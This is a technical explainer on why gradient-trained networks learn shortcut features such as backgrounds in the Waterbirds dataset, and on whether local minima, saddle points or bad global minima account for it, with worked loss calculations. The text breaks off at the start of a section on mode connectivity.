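# Local minima and shortcut features: why gradient descent learns spurious correlations

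## Training, shortcuts and the two meanings of "spurious"

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system predicts well in training by relying on a feature that stops working elsewhere. A network that correctly labels photographs of cows may rely largely on the grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term its modern use in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They collected such cases from vision, language and game-playing systems and argued that many failures that look unrelated follow this pattern. They did not claim to have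 discovered it, and parts of the problem already had names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face.

A common explanation for why networks learn shortcuts is that training gets stuck in a "local minimum", a poor solution that no small adjustment improves, and so never reaches the better one. Whether that is right depends on what training minimises and on which of two unrelated meanings "spurious" has.

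### Loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. For a choice between two classes, code the labels as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A network with weights $w$ turns an input $x$ into a score $f_w(x)$, and the sign of the score is its prediction. A loss function puts a number on how bad that prediction is. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two classes and the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, this is the logistic loss:

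$$\ell(w;x,y)=\log\left(1+e^{-y f_w(x)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.693 for a score of 0, which favors neither class, 0.049 for a score of 3 on the correct side, and 3.049 for a score of 3 on the wrong side. As a score on the correct side grows, the loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)$$

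This is called empirical risk minimisation, and gradient descent carries it out in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, $w\leftarrow w-\eta\nabla L(w)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Because going through all the data for every step is slow, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random sample, called a minibatch. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used minibatches of 128 images from a training set of 4,795 and went through the set 300 times, or about 11,000 steps.

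$L(w)$ includes only training examples, not the conditions in which someone will later use the network. The usual check, a test set split off at random from the same data, doesn't account for those conditions either, because a random split reproduces whatever regularities the training data have.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset that has become a standard test for shortcuts. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, with oceans or lakes as the water backgrounds and bamboo or broadleaf forests as the land backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards) from landbirds, which are all the others. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

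The bird's appearance is the core feature, which defines the label and still predicts it when conditions change. The background is the shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model must work. The spurious correlation is the statistical link between background and label in the training data. A model trained on data with such a correlation may not learn to depend on it.

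Label and background together divide the images into four groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the group sizes as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, but swaps the two kinds of bird when assigning them. The 56 are waterbirds on land, as Sagawa and colleagues state. The two groups in which background and label agree are the majority groups, and the other two are the minority groups. Waterbirds on water therefore count as a majority group, although waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the images.

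Now take a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. For comparison, take another that answers "landbird" to everything.

| Group | Training images | Background-only classifier | Always "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 0% |
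| All images | 4,795 | 95.0% | 76.8% |

The background-only classifier gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right and every one of the 240 minority images wrong. Its average of 95% gives no hint of this, which is why researchers in the field report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, define it as a minimum over the groups. If group $g$ has $m_g$ test examples and the classifier $f$ labels $c_g$ of them correctly, then

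$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\frac{c_g}{m_g}.$$

Both classifiers in the table have a worst-group accuracy of zero, but only one of them uses the background. A low worst-group accuracy means only that the classifier does badly on some group. Identifying the background as the cause requires comparing the accuracies on all four groups.

*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 5,794 images in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced this set so that half of each kind of bird appears on each background, and the background-only classifier would therefore get half of the images right. However, they weight the groups by their share of the training set when they report average test accuracy, which would give the same classifier a score of 95%. Comparing averages between papers therefore requires knowing which weighting each paper uses.

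### Two failures that share a word

In optimisation theory, a "spurious local minimum" is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, define it by two inequalities. With $F$ for the function that training minimises, a point $w$ qualifies if

$$\inf_{v}F(v)\;<\;F(w)\;\le\;F(w')\quad\text{for all } w' \text{ in some neighbourhood of } w.$$

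The right-hand inequality makes $w$ a local minimum. The left-hand one is strict, so lower values exist elsewhere. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) describes spurious minima as "non-global local" minima, and non-global local minimum is the clearer name. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) still follow the older usage in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, where "spurious" refers to the suboptimal points where training gets trapped.

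In "spurious correlation," the word "spurious" describes a relation in the data. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that these correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when the distribution of real-world data shifts. Their definition does not refer to weights or to a loss that training failed to lower.

A network can therefore have the second failure without the first. Sagawa and colleagues observed this when they took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other images, and continued training it on Waterbirds with the average loss. It reached 100% training accuracy in every group, and its training loss fell nearly to zero. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

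The tiny average loss could not have concealed a large loss on the 56 waterbirds on land. No example has a negative loss, so the average loss within a group of $n_g$ examples is at most $(n/n_g)\,L(w)$. For the 56 waterbirds, $n/n_g$ is about 86, so an overall loss of 0.0001 would keep their average loss below 0.009. As the overall loss goes to zero, theirs must too. The logistic loss cannot go below zero, so no appreciably lower training loss was possible. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes shortcut learning in general as reaching minimum loss on the training set but failing outside it.

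A network can depend on a shortcut only partly, as this one did, unlike the background-only classifier in the table. In the training set, 98.4% of the land pictures show landbirds and 85.2% of the water pictures show waterbirds. A classifier that uses only the background cannot get its average logistic loss below about 0.17 on such data. The trained ResNet got far below that, so it must have been using something else in the images as well. It also got 60% of the worst group right at test time, where a background-only classifier would get none.

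Kirichenko and colleagues strengthened the evidence linking the errors to the background by varying the strength of the correlation. Under standard training, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when half the training birds were on the matching background, 73.8% when 95% were, and 38.4% when all were, which left no minority examples in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues found only 60.0% at the same nominal 95% correlation, so the exact figure for standard training on Waterbirds deserves little weight. The drop in accuracy as the correlation strengthens is clear enough.

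A shortcut can also appear while the training loss is still high. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the same training after one pass through the data, accuracy in the worst group was 7.1% on the training images themselves. With the same settings and 300 passes, it was 100%, so the low figure was due to unfinished training rather than a network that was stuck.

### Overfitting, label noise and confounders

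Overfitting and shortcut learning both produce good training scores that don't carry over to other data. An overfitted rule already fails on new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, whereas a shortcut works on those examples and fails only when the data change. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their location instead of their shape. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the first test, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

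On Waterbirds, shortcut learning and overfitting occur together. The 97.3% average accuracy is expected from a shortcut that passes the ordinary test. But the drop in worst-group accuracy from 100% on training images to 60% on test images is ordinary overfitting, confined to a small part of the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how the two problems combine. An overparameterised network, one with more weights than it needs to fit the data, may memorise the few training examples that lack the shortcut and learn little from them about the relevant features.

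Label noise means wrong labels, such as a landbird labelled as a waterbird. It can be hard to distinguish from a minority example, such as a correctly labelled waterbird in a forest, because a network that relies on the background will have a high loss on both. Correcting the labels fixes only the label noise. Waterbirds contains some of each, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports separate results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels. A single wrong label makes up nearly 2% of a group of 56 training images.

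In the causal sense, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither affects the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of wild birds. A bird's build and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so habitat and label correlate. Machine-learning papers often call the background itself the "confounder", which the survey advises against. A shortcut can also arise without a common cause. In the Waterbirds dataset, the experimenters chose each background based on the label, so the label alone was enough to produce the correlation.

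Statisticians use "spurious" in another sense, for any non-causal correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that a correlation can be spurious in this sense and still be dependable. For example, the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither influences the other, but a model that predicted the tide from the light might do reasonably well.

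### When the background is evidence

Real waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so a classifier may do better if it uses the background. Suppose a bird is on water, reeds hide half of it, and the visible half makes "landbird" four times as likely as "waterbird". If 95% of each kind stand on the matching background, and background and visible shape are otherwise unrelated, the water multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds rise from 1:4 to 19:4, so "waterbird" is now the better answer and is correct about 83% of the time. In a place where both kinds stand on water equally often, the factor should be 1 instead of 19. The same classifier would still answer "waterbird" there, although "landbird" would be right 80% of the time.

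If a shortcut is a feature that stops predicting the label where the model is used, then the background is a shortcut in the second place but legitimate evidence in the first. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead counts a correlation as spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, even if the correlation holds in the world at large. It calls such correlations "world-induced" and distinguishes them from "sampling-induced" spurious correlations, which arise only from how someone collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage would be spurious.

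Researchers do not agree on what "spurious" means. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and recorded each paper's reasons for calling a correlation spurious, allowing more than one. Failure to generalise was a reason in 44% of papers, and irrelevance to the task in 36%. Only 4% used a causal definition. Bell and Wang also object that papers which appeal to generalisation rarely specify the conditions to which a model should generalise, and no correlation holds under all conceivable conditions. The objection is fair, but researchers can meet it by naming the conditions. For example, the balanced Waterbirds test set is built so that the background carries no information about the bird.

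## Local minima, saddle points and plateaus in network training

The claim that training "got stuck in a local minimum" is about the shape of the loss function. It can be false because training has only slowed down at a point that is not a minimum, or because it has already reached the lowest possible loss.

### Definitions

A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent stops if it lands exactly on one, because its next step has length zero. In the table, $F$ is the function to minimise.

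| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | $F(w)\le F(v)$ for every $v$ | $F(w)=w^2$ at $w=0$ |
| Local minimum | $F(w)\le F(v)$ for every $v$ in some neighbourhood of $w$ | $F(w)=3w^4-4w^3-12w^2$ at $w=-1$ |
| Saddle point | The gradient is zero, and every neighbourhood contains both higher and lower values | $F(u,v)=u^2-v^2$ at $(0,0)$ |
| Plateau | A region where the gradient is shorter than some small threshold, although much lower values lie further along the way down | $F(w)=1/(1+e^{w})$ for $w<-10$ |

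On the function in the second row, gradient descent with small steps converges to $w=-1$, where the value is −5, from any negative starting point. From any positive starting point, it converges to the global minimum at $w=2$, where the value is −32.

A saddle point delays training without trapping it. If gradient descent on the third function starts at $u=1$, $v=0.001$ with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $u$ by 0.8 and $v$ by 1.2. After 20 steps the function's value is about −0.001 and barely changing, but by step 38 it has fallen below −1. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if $v$ starts at exactly zero.

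Plateaus can last much longer. At $w=-10$ the slope of the last function is about −0.000045, and gradient descent with the same learning rate takes roughly 220,000 steps to reach $w=0$. After that the function keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, as cross-entropy loss does, so it has no global minimum.

Researchers distinguish minima from saddle points by computing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues measure how the function curves. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and it cannot be one if any are negative. If none are negative but some are zero, the Hessian alone cannot determine whether the point is a minimum. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) calls a local minimum strict if every other point nearby is higher and flat if some are equally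 low.

### Small networks that get stuck

Safran and Shamir proved that non-global local minima exist even for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output $[z]_+=\max(0,z)$. In their setup a fixed network, the "teacher", produces the targets, and a "student" network of the same form learns to match them. The teacher has $k$ units with mutually perpendicular weight vectors $v_i$ of length 1, the student has $n$ units with trainable vectors $w_i$, and the loss is

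$$F(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}[w_i\cdot x]_+-\sum_{i=1}^{k}[v_i\cdot x]_+\Big)^2\right],$$

where the entries of $x$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. A student with $n\ge k$ units can copy the teacher, so the lowest loss is zero and any local minimum with a positive loss is non-global. The average covers all possible inputs instead of a finite training set, which excludes overfitting.

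A computer can find a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but that does not prove that a minimum is there. Safran and Shamir closed the gap with a Taylor expansion. If the gradient at $w$ has length at most $\epsilon$, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is $\lambda$, and $B$ bounds the third-order term, then moving a distance $t$ in any direction $u$ gives

$$F(w+tu)\ge F(w)-\epsilon t+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}t^2-\tfrac{B}{6}t^3.$$

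When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the right-hand side exceeds $F(w)$ at some small distance $t$. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius $t$ around $w$ than at $w$ itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. They verified these conditions, using arithmetic free of rounding errors, for student and teacher networks of equal width, from 6 to 20 units.

Gradient descent also ends up in these minima. Out of 1,000 random starts for each network size, 0.3% got stuck with 6 units, 34.6% with 10 and 94% with 20. But the stuck 20-unit networks still accounted for about 99% of the variance in the targets. Their average loss was 0.033, whereas the best constant prediction for that teacher has a loss of about 3.4.

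Huang and colleagues worked out what these minima look like. They gave the teacher 17 units and followed the student's training from 10,000 random starts. They tracked the inner products between the weight vectors instead of simulating every weight. When the inputs are Gaussian, these inner products determine the loss exactly. The final losses clustered at a few discrete levels, each corresponding to a particular number of student units pointing away from the teacher vectors they should have matched.

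Such a reversed unit causes an error, which the other units offset by turning partly towards the missing direction. The gradient is then zero, and no small rotation of the reversed unit lowers the loss. Safran and Shamir's smallest example, with six units, has this form. One student vector has a component of −0.60 along its teacher direction. Each of the other five has a component of 0.99 along its own teacher direction and 0.31 along the reversed unit's teacher direction. The six components along the reversed unit's teacher direction add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's 1.

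Adding student units changes the outcome a great deal:

| Reversed units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

The rows leave out about 4% of the runs with 17 units and 19% of those with 18. One extra unit eliminated the minima with a single reversed unit, but some with two or more remained. To see why, Huang and colleagues took minima from the equal-width case, added an inactive unit and disturbed the weights slightly. The network moved away from the minimum when it had the extra unit and returned to it otherwise, so adding the unit had turned the minimum into a saddle point.

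The exact success rates with extra units are less certain than the table makes them look. Elsewhere in Huang and colleagues' paper, plain gradient descent reaches the global minimum in 64.2% of runs with 18 units and only 77.5% with 19. They write that nearly all runs succeed with one extra unit, but none of their tables supports this. At equal widths of 17, their share of stuck runs is close to Safran and Shamir's (86.8% against 89.7%), but with one extra unit it is 36.9% against 20.9%. Safran and Shamir found no stuck runs with two or more extra units, in networks of up to 20 units.

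How training gets stuck depends on the type of unit. When Huang and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function and trained from a few initializations, they found no reversed units.

Similar traps exist in classification. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that a ReLU network has a bad local minimum on any finite dataset that a linear rule can separate. In the construction, at least half of the examples get zero output from every unit and so contribute no gradient, while the others already score high enough to have zero loss. The paper also gives an example in which a small network very probably converges to a local minimum and a large enough one to a global minimum.

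The random starting point can decide the outcome of training even when the network and the data stay the same. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, proved that for a small convolutional network, a random start leads to the global minimum with some fixed probability and to a non-global one with another. Restarting is therefore a remedy. At the 13% success rate in the table, 20 independent runs would include at least one success about 94% of the time, and it could be identified by its training loss. Du and colleagues' runs also made slow progress for about 50 steps before the loss fell quickly, so anyone who stopped during those steps could have mistaken the plateau for a minimum.

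### Why large networks mostly escape

Large networks have many more directions in which the loss could fall. Suppose that at a critical point the curvature in each of $N$ directions were independently positive or negative with equal probability. The chance that all were positive would be $2^{-N}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten directions and about 1 in $10^{301}$ for a thousand. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014), in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*, made a related argument using results from statistical physics and random matrix theory. They concluded that saddle points are a greater difficulty than local minima in high dimensions, and that the plateaus around saddle points slow training and look like local minima. Members of the group returned to the problem in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014).

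Anna Choromanska and colleagues reached a similar view in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) by comparing a network's loss to the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of many randomly coupled magnets. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) explains that the lowest critical points of that energy lie in a band that starts at the global minimum, and that critical points outside the band become exponentially rare as the dimension grows. If network losses had the same structure, most local minima would be nearly as good as the global one.

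Choromanska and colleagues supported the link between network losses and spin glasses with experiments, but deriving it mathematically requires independent weights, among other simplifications. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) lists four approximations that together turn the loss into a random Gaussian function on a sphere. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and its data very strong in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020). According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent research has stopped trying to derive explicit links and uses spin glasses as a simplified setting for studying gradient descent.

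Safran and Shamir's results show that the number of directions alone is an unreliable guide to how often training ends in a local minimum. Their largest student network has 400 weights, so treating the curvature in each direction as a coin flip would make local minima extremely rare among its critical points, yet 94% of the runs ended in a non-global one. The loss of an actual network is not a random function, and the minima they found are highly symmetric.

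Experiments on practical image networks are more persuasive. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with random ones. SGD with unchanged settings fitted the random labels perfectly. Test error was 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Random labels have no pattern that could make the task easier, so if poor local minima commonly trapped such networks, some training errors should have remained. The result shows that ordinary training did not end in poor minima, though the networks may still have them.

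Those networks were overparameterised relative to their training data, whereas Huang and colleagues call a student network overparameterised when it has more units than its teacher.

### Removing minima with a skip connection

Adding hidden units does not always remove non-global local minima. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with three hidden units and two inputs for which these minima remain at every student width from three upwards. Adding a skip connection, here a trainable linear function of the input that is added to the output, removes them. They proved that when both networks have skip connections, every local minimum has zero loss if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, the student's output weights are non-negative, and the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane.

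The proof starts from the identity $[z]_+=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12 z$, which splits each unit into a symmetric part and a linear part. Write each student unit as a size $s_i$ times a direction $w_i$ of length 1, and each teacher unit as $t_k$ times $v_k$. The loss without a skip connection is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{symmetric}}+\tfrac18\Big\|\sum_i s_i w_i-\sum_k t_k v_k\Big\|^2 .$$

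A trainable skip connection can reduce the last term to zero whatever the directions of the units, which suggests why reversed units stop being a problem. A reversed unit computes $[-z]_+$, and $[-z]_+ + z=[z]_+$, so the skip connection only has to supply the missing $z$ and the other units need not compensate. The theorem does not cover the teacher in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because 17 perpendicular vectors do not fit in a plane. Nor does it establish how often training reaches the minima that remain without a skip connection. Zimmermann and colleagues used generative AI heavily to find their proofs, and they provide versions that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify.

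### Global minima that generalise badly

Networks that reach the same lowest training loss can learn different functions. For example, the predictor $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ exactly fits a single training example with $x_1=x_2=1$ and target 1 whenever $w_1+w_2=1$, so the global minima form a line. The weight pairs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both on this line, but they give different predictions whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. For a network with $m$ weights and $n<m$ training examples, E and colleagues report that the solutions with no training error form a surface of dimension $m-n$, and that some of them generalise very poorly.

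Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, deliberately led SGD to global minima that generalize poorly. They first trained networks on randomly labelled copies of the training images, with some pixels blanked out, and then continued from those weights with the correct labels. For comparison, they trained networks on the correct labels from an ordinary random start. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, both methods reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 84.8% from the ordinary start and 56.0% from the random-label start. They measured accuracy, so "global minimum" here means a near-perfect fit to the training data.

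When the network that had memorised random labels was trained on new ones, its weights moved a distance of only 0.21 relative to their final size, compared with 0.95 from an ordinary initialisation. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD repairing a bad model just enough to fit the new labels.

They then added three common techniques: data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the images; $\ell_2$ regularisation, which penalises large weights; and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

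| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy, ordinary start | Test accuracy, random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With $\ell_2$ regularisation | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case. Liu and colleagues mainly credit regularisation, which makes complicated models look worse and so helps SGD leave them. Momentum is harder to explain this way, because it changes only the path that training takes, not the data or the loss, and on its own it closed nearly the whole gap.

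In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training networks on randomly labelled images first helped them learn from different images in some settings and hurt in others. Liu and colleagues' networks instead had to relearn the same images whose random labels they had memorised. Nobody would choose that starting point in practice, but the ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds did not start that way and still combined a perfect fit with poor worst-group accuracy.

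## Whether a shortcut solution is a local minimum

According to a popular argument, if a network relies on a shortcut when a better solution using the core feature exists, gradient descent must be stuck in a local minimum. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) speculate along these lines in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, suggesting that once a network finds the minimum belonging to a shortcut, it permanently loses some of its ability to find solutions that generalise well.

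The problem is that "better" must mean a lower training loss, not better performance where the model will be used. Three small calculations, derived from the definition of the logistic loss rather than taken from a published study, show when the argument holds. In each, the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common, and the shortcut $s$ is also $+1$ or $-1$.

### When the shortcut always agrees with the label

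Suppose the shortcut $s$ and the core feature $c$ both equal the label on every training example, and the score is $f=as+bc$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, which depends only on the sum of the two weights. A classifier that uses only the shortcut, with $a=10$ and $b=0$, has a loss of 0.000045, the same as one that uses only the core feature, with $a=0$ and $b=10$. Increasing either weight drives the loss towards zero, so training can reach as low a loss with the shortcut as with the core feature.

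D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those predictors may behave very differently once the data change. To test this, they trained production-grade models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. In all four areas, models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests, and two runs that differ only in their seed can even learn different shortcuts.

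Training data can also favour the shortcut outright. Suppose the core feature matches the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 95% of the time, independently of each other for a given label. The loss is then lowest at $a=\ln 19\approx 2.94$ and $b=\ln 9\approx 2.20$. This is the only global minimum, but the classifier gets every minority example wrong because the shortcut outweighs the core feature whenever the two disagree. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural failures and expect every run to show the same defect. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, in which case the best predictor on those data has to use the ink.

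### When the shortcut agrees 95% of the time

Now let the core feature equal the label on every example again, while the shortcut agrees with it on 95% of them. The best classifier that uses only the shortcut has $a=\ln 19$ and $b=0$, and it gives the label indicated by the shortcut a probability of 95%. Its loss is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.199$$

nats, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. Lower values certainly exist, because the core feature alone can bring the loss as close to zero as desired. To see whether training is stuck here, take the slope with respect to the core weight:

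$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}\right]=-(0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95)=-0.095.$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, which is 0.05 on majority examples and 0.95 on minority ones. At the start of training, with both weights at zero, the slope for the core weight is −0.5, so the shortcut has reduced it to less than a fifth of its original size. Half of what remains comes from the 5% of examples in the minority groups. The slope is not zero, so this point is not a critical point and can't be a minimum. Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 with $a$ fixed lowers the loss to 0.122.

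Both classifiers are logistic regressions, so their loss is a convex function of the weights and has no non-global local minima. Logistic regression can still learn a shortcut. Suppose that both features always match the label, as in the first calculation, but the shortcut input is three times as large, with values $+3$ and $-3$. If gradient descent starts from zero, each step moves $a$ three times as far as $b$. The shortcut then contributes nine times as much to the score as the core feature, because its weight and its input are each three times as large. The training loss falls towards zero, and the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree.

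### When the core feature is an XOR

The argument can be right if the core feature is harder to compute. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common, and let the label be $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal. This is the exclusive-or, or XOR, and $y=-x_1x_2$. Neither input says anything about the label on its own. The shortcut again agrees with the label 95% of the time, whichever combination occurs. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases:

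$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,[\,p_jx_1+q_jx_2+r_js\,]_+$$

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the same task with additional inputs that are pure noise.

Suppose that every unit has a non-zero weight on the shortcut and zero weights on the other two inputs, and that the output weights make the score $2.94s$. The loss is 0.199, as before. Small changes cannot lower it, for the following reasons:

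1. Each unit stays on for the same examples as long as $|p_j|+|q_j|<|r_j|$, because the sign of its input is then the sign of $r_js$.
2. Among examples with the same value of $s$, each unit is therefore either always on or always off. The score has the form $A_s+B_sx_1+C_sx_2$, which is linear in the XOR inputs.
3. Among examples that also share a label, the pair $(x_1,x_2)$ takes two opposite values equally often, such as $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The terms with $B_s$ and $C_s$ cancel on average, and the average score is $A_s$.
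4. The logistic loss is convex in the score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss in each group is at least the loss at the average score. The terms with $B_s$ and $C_s$ therefore cannot help, and a score that depends only on $s$ cannot get below 0.199.

This point is a true local minimum. It is also non-global if the network has at least four units, because LaBonte and Muthukumar give a four-unit network that computes the label exactly:

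$$\tfrac12\big([x_1-x_2]_+ +[x_2-x_1]_+ -[x_1+x_2]_+ -[-x_1-x_2]_+\big)$$

Multiplying its output by a large number brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

Adding one unit with all its weights at zero turns the minimum into a saddle point. If the new unit's input weights become $\epsilon$ on $x_1$ and $-\epsilon$ on $x_2$, with $\epsilon$ positive, and its output weight becomes $\delta$, it switches on only for the combination $(1,-1)$, whose label is always $+1$, and adds $2\epsilon\delta$ to the score there. That combination makes up a quarter of the data, and the average probability of the wrong label on it is 0.095, so the loss changes by about $-0.0475\,\epsilon\delta$, falling if $\delta$ is positive and rising if $\delta$ is negative. The gradient at the starting point is zero because the change is a product of two small numbers. A unit with a zero output weight but a non-zero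 shortcut weight doesn't allow the loss to fall this way, because small changes leave its on-off pattern fixed, as they do for all the other units.

A random start rarely satisfies the condition in step 1 for every unit. If a unit's three input weights are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, its shortcut weight exceeds the other two combined with probability about 0.22. In a network with ten units, all ten would do so in roughly one start in 4.5 million. Training can still move the units toward the condition, because SGD learns the shortcut first on this task. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR too if the share of minority examples stays constant.

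*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proved a much more general result for networks with biases and the squared loss. For almost any dataset that no linear function fits exactly, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two or more units has a local minimum that is not global and has the same loss as the best linear fit. The construction sets the biases so that every unit is active on every example. The network is then linear on the data and stays linear under small parameter changes, so no small change can lower the loss below that of the best linear fit. The same construction works for wider networks, so adding units does not remove these minima.

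*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) extends this kind of result to deeper networks and also tests whether training ends up in such minima. A ResNet-18 reached only poor solutions on CIFAR-10 when its biases started very large, but nobody initializes networks this way in normal use. A network stuck this way would also have a visibly high training loss, unlike the ResNet-50 that fitted Waterbirds almost perfectly.

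### Barriers between trained networks

Low-loss solutions could still lie in separate regions, or basins, with a different strategy in each. The usual way to look for such regions is linear interpolation. Researchers take the weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of two trained networks and measure the loss at points on the straight line between them. The height of the barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

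Two such networks are mode connected if a path of low loss joins them, and linearly mode connected if the straight line between them is such a path.

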